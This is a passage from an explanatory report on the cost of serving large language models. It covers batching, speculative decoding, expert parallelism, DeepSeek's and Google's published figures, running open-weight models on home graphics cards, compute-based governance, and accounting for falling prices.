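With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass of the large model yields 3.7 tokens on average. This includes one token that the large model always supplies itself, either to replace a rejected guess or to follow the last guess if all are accepted. If each guess takes 5% as long as a full pass, the speedup is about threefold. At an acceptance rate of 50%, it is only 1.6-fold.

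Leviathan and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-weight model, which ran 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast as the standard version. However, they served one request at a time, which leaves the most arithmetic capacity unused. In the H100 example, 64 users with five guesses each, plus each user's latest confirmed token, would put 384 tokens into every pass. With short texts, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 tokens, so checking the guesses would slow the pass down.

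Busy services therefore have to choose which guesses to check. Riley (2026) describes DeepSeek's method, DSpark, in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. A draft model proposes five tokens, and a small extra component estimates which of them the large model will accept. The system checks only those most likely to be accepted, which reduces the number of tokens checked by about 30%. DeepSeek estimates this raises throughput by 4% to 7% at its normal load.

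### Separate machines for prompts and answers

A long prompt can delay answers to other users on the same chip. The example model needs at least three seconds of arithmetic to process a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and if the chip does this all at once, the other users' answers stop for that time. The software can split the prompt into pieces and process them between answer tokens, but each piece still causes a small delay.

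Another solution is to process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. The operator can then choose the batch size, and even the type of chip, to suit each job. The first group sends its finished cache to the second. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the example model's cache is 10 gigabytes, and sending it over a 50-gigabyte-a-second link takes about 0.2 seconds.

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chatbot, programming and summarisation requests. It counted only requests handled within set limits on the wait for the first token and the delay between later ones. DistServe could serve up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, including vLLM, while keeping over 90% within the limits. A customer who doesn't mind pauses would see much less benefit.

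Microsoft's *Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) compared the cost and throughput of ordinary clusters, in which every machine both processes prompts and writes answers, with those of clusters that split the two jobs between machines. It used records of real programming and chat requests. The split designs gave 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. One of them used H100s for prompts and older A100s for answers, since writing answers benefits little from an H100's faster arithmetic.

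### Spreading the experts over many chips

A large batch uses nearly all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, but each expert may process very few tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token. With eight chips and 64 users per chip, a pass handles 512 tokens, so each expert receives only 16 on average.

*Expert parallelism* puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Suppose 128 chips, again with 64 users each, share one copy of the model. Each pass now handles 8,192 tokens and each expert receives 256, so a chip that reads an expert's weights once can use them for 16 times as many tokens as before. Each chip's share of the experts also shrinks from about 82 gigabytes to 5, which leaves far more room for caches. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of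 545%* reports that DeepSeek chose this design mainly for the larger batch.

This arrangement requires a lot of communication, because every token's intermediate results travel to other chips and back in every such layer. DeepSeek hides much of the delay by splitting each batch in two and processing one half while the other half's data are in transit. A chip that holds a popular expert can also receive more tokens than the rest, and the others then have to wait for it, so DeepSeek places extra copies of busy experts on other chips.

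The best public test of the method comes from outside DeepSeek. In 2025 the SGLang team served DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s and got up to five times as many output tokens as when they divided each weight matrix among the same chips. That figure includes the benefit of processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips.

In early 2025, DeepSeek used 32 chips to process prompts and 144 to generate answers. For its newer V4.1-Flash, Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* reports 2 to 8 chips for prompts and 64 to 128 for answers. According to Riley, the smallest arrangement DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 chips for prompts and 64 for answers.

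The highest gains from Orca, vLLM, SGLang, speculative decoding and DistServe can't be multiplied to estimate a combined gain, because each test used the workload and limits on delay that suited its method, and several of the methods use the same idle arithmetic capacity. Multiplying them would give a factor of about 24,000, and no real service has improved that much through these methods.

### Long agent sessions in 2026

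Most of those tests used short requests. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a newer open benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using the coding agent Claude Code. In the tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Serving such sessions cheaply depends largely on finding the earlier text in a cache.

As in the earlier comparison of the B200 and B300, extra memory helps more than its size suggests. An eight-chip B300 server has 50% more HBM than a B200 server but room for about twice as much cache, 43 million tokens against 22 million. With 384 sessions at once, the B300s had 91% of the input cached in HBM. With only 196 sessions, the B200s had 73% cached in HBM and nearly 20% in the host computer's ordinary memory.

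Fetching a cache from ordinary memory is slow, but still faster than recomputing it. With DeepSeek's V4 design, a vLLM update that allowed such fetching raised output by 82% and cut average request time by 47%, compared with recomputing whatever no longer fitted in HBM.

The request also has to reach the chip that holds its cache. In a test of the model MiniMax M3 with 32 sessions, each of four chips kept a separate cache. Requests often went to the wrong chip, and the system found only 29% of the input in the cache, although 96% had been available.

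Processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips gives mixed results. Nvidia's most competitive systems for V4-Pro rely on this split, but AMD's version brought only slight gains at high throughput and did worse than an unsplit system when users wanted fast answers. Spreading experts over many chips isn't always worthwhile either. The best GB300 systems used 32 chips to generate V4-Pro's answers, but for MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers gave more output per dollar than whole racks of linked chips. Quilici and colleagues suggest that too few users were active to keep all of M3's experts busy.

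Some changes improve one measure but worsen another. One change to SGLang made the chips generate some answer tokens between prompts. For V4-Pro, output rose by 141% and the longest pauses between tokens almost disappeared, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are well above the 5 to 10 seconds that Quilici and colleagues regard as the limit for a live service.

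Speed tests can also miss wrong answers. One fault in SGLang put cached text in the wrong place when separate chips processed the prompts and generated the answers. In a check with a shared text of 127,500 tokens, the model found the hidden fact in 2 of 128 attempts before the repair and in all 128 after it. The faulty version would still have done well in a test of throughput alone.

AgentX resembles commercial use much more closely than a test with invented requests does, and anyone can inspect its data. But its sessions come from one company's programmers, and an assistant that answers short, unrelated questions would reuse far less from its cache.

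### Throughput against each user's speed

The worked example showed total output rising as each user's speed fell. MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that began in November 2026, measures this trade-off on real systems by repeating the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system:

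| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

One request in ten waits longer than the time in the last column. If both runs use the same number of chips, a token costs 61 times as much at the faster setting, but users get only five times the speed. An operator can therefore cut its cost per token sharply by making customers wait longer, without improving anything.

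A fair comparison of chips has to fix the speed each user gets. NVIDIA (2026) sets a minimum of 50 tokens a second per user in its comparison using Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. At that speed, 32 Vera Rubin chips produced 41,414 tokens a second, and 48 of the older GB300 chips produced 2,210. Per kilowatt, the newer system produced 11 times as many tokens a second.

The ratio would probably differ at another speed. The GB300 system was handling one request per chip, 48 in all, so it gained almost nothing from batching, while the Vera Rubin system handled 32 per chip. A lower minimum speed might have let the GB300 system batch more requests and narrow the gap somewhat. The Vera Rubin results were also provisional, because MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, had not yet verified them.

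Buyers may also care more about how soon a chip starts answering than about its total output. In a November test on the AgentX benchmark, Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the GB300 started its answers sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

### DeepSeek's accounts

A real service has quiet nights and sudden peaks, unlike a benchmark, which keeps a machine busy with a chosen load. DeepSeek published figures for serving its V3 and R1 models over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. According to The Decoder, it used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 accelerators. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, they would have cost $87,072 for the day.

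Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the day's traffic figures. The last three rows below are calculated from those figures and R1's list prices at the time.

| | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the day | 608 billion, 56% of them from the cache | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Servers needed for the day | 95.5 | 131.4 |
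| Cost per million tokens | 6 cents | 30 cents |
| Price per million tokens | 14 cents if cached, otherwise 55 cents | $2.19 |

The two server figures add up to 226.9, almost exactly DeepSeek's total, so the published numbers are consistent. That doesn't confirm them, since DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals.

Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Each chip generating answers produced 1,850 tokens a second, so about 88 users were sharing it. DeepSeek could batch this many users together because its compressed cache is small. With an average text of 4,989 tokens and 70 kilobytes per token, the 88 caches would take up 31 gigabytes.

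If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, the day's revenue would have been $562,027, which is 545% more than the servers cost. DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that actual revenue was "substantially lower", partly because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services. V3 was also cheaper than R1, and the calculation leaves out the costs of training, research and staff.

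DeepSeek also counted servers only while they were answering users, because at night it moved some of them to research and training. A company with no other work for its chips would have to pay for its peak number of servers all day. DeepSeek's peak was 278 servers, and running them all for a day would have cost $106,752, or 23% more than the cost it counted.

Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's figures for traffic, rent or number of servers, but they have shown that its reported speed is plausible. Using 96 H100s, the SGLang team produced 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, about 50% more than DeepSeek reported. The SGLang test was run under easier conditions, with 2,000-token prompts and a constant load.

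### Google's energy per prompt

Google has published energy use instead of cost. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of that and their host computers 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02. The figure excludes training, users' own devices and the network outside the data centre.

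A typical benchmark would have given a much lower number. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Benchmark costs may need a similar correction before anyone compares them with the costs of a real service.

The energy used per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. It also says emissions per prompt from making the hardware fell 36-fold because each prompt needed less machine time. The reduction in machine time matters more for cost than the energy saving does, since the electricity for a 0.24 watt-hour prompt costs only about 0.002 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

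Google's definition of the median makes the 33-fold fall hard to interpret. Google calculates each model's average energy per prompt, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 5. If the large model's share of prompts drops from 60% to 40%, the median falls 25-fold while the average across all prompts falls by only 31%, although neither model has become more efficient.

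Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much of the decline came from such a shift. They list smaller distilled models, speculative decoding and larger batches among the causes, but give no separate figures for the last two. They also give no figures for the length or quality of the answers. The report is therefore good evidence that a typical prompt became much cheaper to serve, but only the 1.4-fold gain from busier machines clearly comes from serving.

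### DeepInfer and the missing numbers

DeepSeek released its newest figures with DeepInfer in October 2026. Riley, citing DeepSeek's accompanying document, reports that one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times the total in the 2025 account. Revenue at off-peak prices is $38 per GPU-hour, compared with a theoretical $13 in 2025.

The $38 in revenue is nearly 20 times the $1.94 estimated earlier for a chip-hour, which suggests that DeepSeek's prices are far above its running costs. But the real margin is smaller if the $38 is for a fully loaded chip or includes tokens that DeepSeek gives away. The rise from $13 doesn't measure how much the software improved, because the chips, the model and the prices have all changed.

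The released code lets other companies test parts of the system, though only with V4.1-Flash. To work out the whole service's cost per token, they would also need the number of chips in the cluster, the hours they stand idle, and the share of the 155 trillion tokens that came from the cache. Cached tokens take so little work that the total alone is a poor guide to how much computing the cluster does.

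## Observations of consumer hardware: what reaches a home machine, and when

DeepSeek's low costs depend on thousands of users sharing its chips. Someone running a model at home has one graphics card, usually handling one conversation at a time, and can use only models with published weights. Even so, models that fit on a gaming card have matched the exam scores of the best closed models within about a year.

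### The 2025 comparison

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit entirely in one gaming card's memory at four bits per weight. It allowed up to 28 billion weights while the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card, and up to 40 billion after the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 replaced it. Epoch AI then drew a trend line through the top scores of each group and measured the time gap between the two lines.

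| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74% in July 2025.

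The index includes the two exams, so the four results aren't independent. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in ordinary use somewhat longer. The users' votes are harder to prepare for than a published exam, and they show the longest lag.

### What newer measurements say

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to October 2026, includes no update on models that run on home graphics cards. The newer studies it lists cover open-weight models of any size. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.

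The lag is longer on more specialised tests. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in computer security and about 7 months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

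These models are far too big for a gaming card. The top five in alexcloudstar's *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* (2026) have between 552 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. A home-sized model can't beat the best open-weight model of any size, so the home lag on each of these tests must be at least as long as the open-weight lag.

Several strong models released in 2026 do fit. The sizes below assume 4.5 bits per weight, except for gpt-oss-20b, which averages about 5.3.

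| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Size | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 14 GB | 16 GB of memory |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 15 GB | 24 GB card |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | all | 15 GB | 24 GB card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | all | 17 GB | 24 or 32 GB card |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 66 GB | 128 GB laptop |

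Some laptops have enough memory for the last one. In Nvidia's RTX Spark machines, for example, the processor and graphics chip share up to 128 gigabytes (Rastogi, 2026, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*). Phones are much more limited. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 51 gigabytes a second could run a model with 4 billion 4.5-bit weights at up to 23 tokens a second, but its other apps need memory too.

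### Long agent tasks

Unlike a model answering a single exam question, an agent may have to take hundreds of steps without a serious mistake. Alibaba's Qwen team published agent results for Qwen3.8-27B when it released the model in August 2026. The table compares Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor and with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
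|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole program) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Taken at face value, the benchmark scores put the home model about six months behind, but the real gap may be larger. The Qwen team wrote CoWorkBench itself. On SWE-bench Pro, the team corrected faulty tasks and retested the other models, but used Anthropic's official score for Opus. One user on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, complains that the model is tuned to the benchmarks. A home user would also have to quantise the weights, which can degrade long answers more than short ones.

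Home-sized models look weaker in independent results. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) tested models on quantum-programming exercises, where Gemma 4 31B scored 68.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists estimate that open models usually lag by six months to a year and find them less useful in practice for general theoretical work. Both sources suggest that benchmark tables make small models look closer to the frontier than they are, though neither measures long agent tasks.

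A lag of about a year therefore still seems right for exams, but the lag is probably longer for long agent tasks, because much larger open models already trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests. Osman (2026) is more optimistic about the next step and forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in about 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, one of 2026's large open-weight models.

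### A memory budget

A model with 32 billion weights at 4.5 bits each needs 32 × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 18 gigabytes for its weights, and the software needs about two more. If the model has 64 layers, and each stores keys and values for eight heads with 128 numbers per head, a 16-bit KV cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 262 kilobytes, per token.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB |
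| Left for the cache | 4 GB | 12 GB |
| Longest text, 16-bit cache | 15,000 tokens | 46,000 tokens |
| Longest text, 8-bit cache | 31,000 tokens | 92,000 tokens |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Maximum speed, short text | 56 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Maximum speed, full cache | 46 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |

Either card can generate text faster than most people read. But the coding-agent sessions in AgentX had a median input of 88,000 tokens, which fits only on the larger card, and only with an 8-bit cache.

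Newer designs need less memory for each token of context. Qwen3.8-27B stores ordinary keys and values in only 16 of its 64 layers, so a 16-bit cache takes 66 kilobytes per token. A 24-gigabyte card would have nearly 7 gigabytes left after the weights and software, enough for about 100,000 tokens. In its 2025 comparison, Epoch AI set aside about as much memory for only 8,000 tokens.

Actual speeds are below these bandwidth limits. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports severe software bottlenecks in its tests of Qwen3.8-27B. The gap can be large for a mixture of experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses 3 billion weights per token, so an RTX 4090's bandwidth would allow almost 600 tokens a second, but the blog intelligibberish (2026) puts the expected speed on 24-gigabyte cards at a little over 100.

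A model that doesn't fit in the graphics chip's memory can keep some of its weights in the computer's ordinary memory, but that memory is slower, so every token takes longer. One Hugging Face user ran Qwen3.6-27B on a laptop with a 12-gigabyte graphics chip and got 4.7 tokens a second. The laptop read prompts at only 7.2 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token prompt would take 23 minutes. Another user fitted the model into less memory with 3-bit weights and got about 20 tokens a second, but found that it didn't handle tasks well.

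Mixtures of experts are less affected because they read only a small share of their weights for each token. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary memory. A frontier-sized model can therefore run at home, though not cheaply. The main network alone takes up 276 gigabytes, and that much DDR5 would have cost about $2,800 at December 2025 shop prices.

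### Which savings carry over

| Saving | Does it help one user at home? |
|---|---|
| Better training methods and distillation | Yes. The developer pays for the training, and a smaller model can do the same work. |
| Quantisation | Yes. It makes larger models fit and reduces the reading for each token. |
| Smaller KV caches | Yes, mainly by making room for longer texts. |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, if there is room for the draft model. One user leaves plenty of arithmetic capacity idle. |
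| Reusing earlier text | Yes, but only the user's own. |
| Mixture of experts | Partly. It raises speed, but all the weights still need memory. |
| Compilers and tuned code | Partly. Somebody has to write a version for the home card. |
| Large batches and spreading experts over many chips | Mostly no. There are too few requests to share the work. |
| Better chip yields and packaging | Only if makers pass the savings on. |
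| Denser memory | Not at present, because the memory shortage has raised prices. |

Batching makes the biggest difference. In the earlier H100 example, a million tokens cost $5.04 with one user and 11 cents with 125. A home card benefits somewhat if its owner runs several agents at once, but each agent needs its own cache.

Savings from chip manufacturing are the least certain to reach home users. Nvidia can sell its chips to data centres at a high margin, so it has little reason to lower the price of gaming cards when a wafer produces more working dies. Home users gain more from a new model that runs on the card they already own.

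### Owning a card or buying tokens

Suppose an RTX 5090 costs $2,500, roughly its 2025 price, and lasts four years. It generates 60 tokens a second, the computer draws 600 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Use | Card, per million tokens | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day, every day | $0.33 | $0.42 | $0.75 |
| Four hours a day | $1.98 | $0.42 | $2.40 |
| One hour a day | $7.92 | $0.42 | $8.34 |

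For comparison, OpenAI sells output from GPT-5.6 Luna, probably a stronger model, at $1.20 per million tokens. A used RTX 3090 for $750 would lower the one-hour figure to about $3.75, if it generates 43 tokens a second and the computer draws 450 watts. Someone who already owns a gaming card needs to count only the electricity, but even that costs three times as much per million tokens as the chip rental in the H100 example with 64 users, which was 14 cents.

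The comparison is closer for agents, because online services also charge for prompts. At the 15 cents per million input tokens that intelligibberish quotes for Mistral Small 4, an 88,000-token prompt costs 1.3 cents. The 413 output tokens in a median AgentX request would cost a twentieth of a cent at Luna's price. Online services discount cached text, but rereading a saved cache at home costs almost nothing. A person who runs an agent for many hours a day could therefore save money with a card, if the home model can do the work.

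Most other buyers need a different reason to own one. Running a model locally keeps their private data on their own machine, and no company can withdraw the model or raise its price.

### Access and performance

Falling costs help the largest developers as well as people at home. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model of training. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations that depends on the hardware, *f*ₕ, and algorithms, *f*ₐ, turn those operations into performance:

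**performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))**

As both functions improve over time, a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and a fixed investment buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a laboratory can spend $1 billion on training, a company $10 million and an individual $10,000. Training a model with a new ability takes the laboratory's whole budget, and that cost then falls sixfold a year. The company can afford to train such a model after 2.6 years and the individual after 6.4. By then, the laboratory's $1 billion buys 100,000 times as much effective training as it did at the start, so the laboratory is still far ahead.

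If the laboratory also increases its spending, or keeps its best methods secret, its lead grows. A ceiling on useful performance shrinks it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had almost nothing left to gain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses a similar argument about benchmarks. On any test with a maximum score, small and large models eventually all score near the top, even if their training compute never converges. A shrinking gap on such a test is therefore weak evidence that home models are catching up on long, open-ended tasks.

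The basic model assumes that people use only AI systems they can train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption because a large developer can publish its weights. Home users have therefore waited about a year for a system that reaches a given exam score, instead of the six years in the example.

### What this means for rules based on compute

Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI depend on frontier training needing a large amount of computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Such an agreement would work only if dangerous models need large clusters and anything trained below the threshold is safe.

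Better algorithms weaken both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. Compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

If training such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the requirement would have to fall roughly 33,000-fold before a gaming card could train it in a year. A card that manages 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second can do about 3 × 10²¹ in that time.

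| Compute needed, divided each year by | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 2.5 |

The first rate is Forethought's estimate for a developer with a small, fixed budget, converted to a yearly figure. It may be more relevant to home machines, because many of the best methods save more at large scale. Memory is also an obstacle, since standard training methods need about 16 bytes per weight. A 32-gigabyte card can therefore train only 2 billion weights unless it keeps some of the data elsewhere.

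Unmonitored clusters would become a problem much sooner. A thousand such cards could do 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and the remaining 33-fold gap would close in about two years at the sixfold rate or just over three at the threefold rate. After Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN argued that unmonitored compute may already be close to dangerous. The largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

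The frontier's continuing lead counts against part of Barnett's argument. New dangers will probably appear first in models from the companies that invest the most, so monitoring those companies would give governments warning, and their stronger models could help with defence. Pilz and colleagues expect such oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better one exists, and defence may not keep up in every field.

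Released weights create a more immediate problem, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

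Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the home-card comparison that frontier abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This forecast depends on developers continuing to publish the weights of capable models. A government can inspect these models before release as long as training them takes a large cluster, but a training threshold has no effect on a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

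## Accounting studies: how much each cause contributes

Price records show how much the cost of an answer has fallen in total, while retraining experiments and same-hardware benchmarks each measure the effect of one possible cause. A few studies start from the total and estimate how much each cause contributed.

### Splitting a price fall into factors

Suppose the price of a task falls from $12 to $1 because chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective, better models and software need a quarter of the computation, and the seller halves its markup (the ratio of price to cost). The factors multiply to give the 12-fold fall: 1.5 × 4 × 2 = 12.

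Dollars are a poor unit for dividing up the credit, because each improvement's share depends on the order in which we apply them. The same chip improvement saves $4 if we apply it first, when it takes the price from $12 to $8, but only 50 cents if we apply it last, when it takes the price from $1.50 to $1. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning the product of the improvements into a sum, in which each improvement contributes the same amount in any order.

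| Cause | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 | 0.41 | 16% |
| Models and software | 4 | 1.39 | 56% |
| Markup | 2 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Total | 12 | 2.48 | 100% |

### Hardware, competition and the remainder

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues apply this idea to real prices. They can't see sellers' costs, so they use open-weight models to limit the effect of markups. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divide the yearly price fall for open-weight models by the yearly improvement in hardware and interpret the result as algorithmic progress. They attribute any faster price fall for closed models to shrinking markups.

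The table multiplies out their results for two benchmarks. For the competition row, it compares all models with the open-weight ones.

| Price divided each year by | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row ÷ second) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, the remainder accounts for 70% of the fall on the science exam and 48% on the mathematics test. Hardware accounts for 21% and 15%, respectively.

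The two remainders agree closely, but both are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. They also depend on leaving out models that weren't good value. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Adjusting for hardware reduces that to 0.85, which would imply that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold rate describes only the best-value models.

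### How well the assumptions hold

The hardware figure comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), in which Epoch AI calculated the trend from the release prices of leading chips, including each chip's share of the server cost. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43, but 30% more performance per dollar is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the remainder on the science exam from 3.2 to 3.5.

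In a newer series, however, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar of newly bought chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Most of the price data in *The Price of Progress* come from the later period, and dividing by 2 to account for this doubling would leave a remainder of 2.3. The right divisor is probably smaller, since companies were still serving models on older chips.

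Both hardware series use arithmetic performance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agent work has grown faster than arithmetic performance. Any hardware gain that the divisor doesn't capture is counted in the remainder.

Markups on open-weight models can also be large. At list prices, DeepSeek's theoretical revenue in 2025 was about 6.5 times the cost of its servers, even though anyone could download the weights. If a seller with that markup cut its price to twice its cost, the price would fall 3.2-fold without any technical progress, which is as much as the whole yearly remainder.

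The remainder combines several causes. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better data, distillation and mixtures of experts, and the calculation also puts quantisation, tuned code and serving software there. Some of these savings lower the buyer's price only by increasing the developer's earlier spending on training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference computation about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation on training.

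### Measuring models and chips directly

Researchers can avoid the problem of markups by measuring electricity instead of prices. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran more than 20 models on several kinds of chip and divided each model's accuracy by the power the chip drew. They gave each model chat and reasoning questions one at a time. They counted a chat answer as correct if a language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

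The table shows the best local model and chip they chose for each year. The last column is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Correct | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

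Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models, which is the rise in accuracy, and a factor of 1.7 to chips, which is the fall in power. Accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes, rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 32% of the improvement per watt and 61% of the improvement per joule. Accuracy per joule is the better guide to cost, because a slow answer occupies a chip for longer.

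The chip factor may be too high because the 2023 starting point, the Quadro, was already an old chip: Nvidia's data sheet for it dates from 2019. Some of the time saved may also come from the change of model, since gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion weights per token and Mixtral uses about 12.9 billion.

The model factor isn't comparable with a price fall at fixed performance, because the later model also answers questions that the earlier one couldn't. It also can't grow much further on these questions, since accuracy can rise at most another 1.4-fold from 71.3%. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 as similar to their own estimate, but the 3.1 covers about two years, which is roughly 1.8-fold a year, while their estimate is for one year.

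### Pooling the estimates

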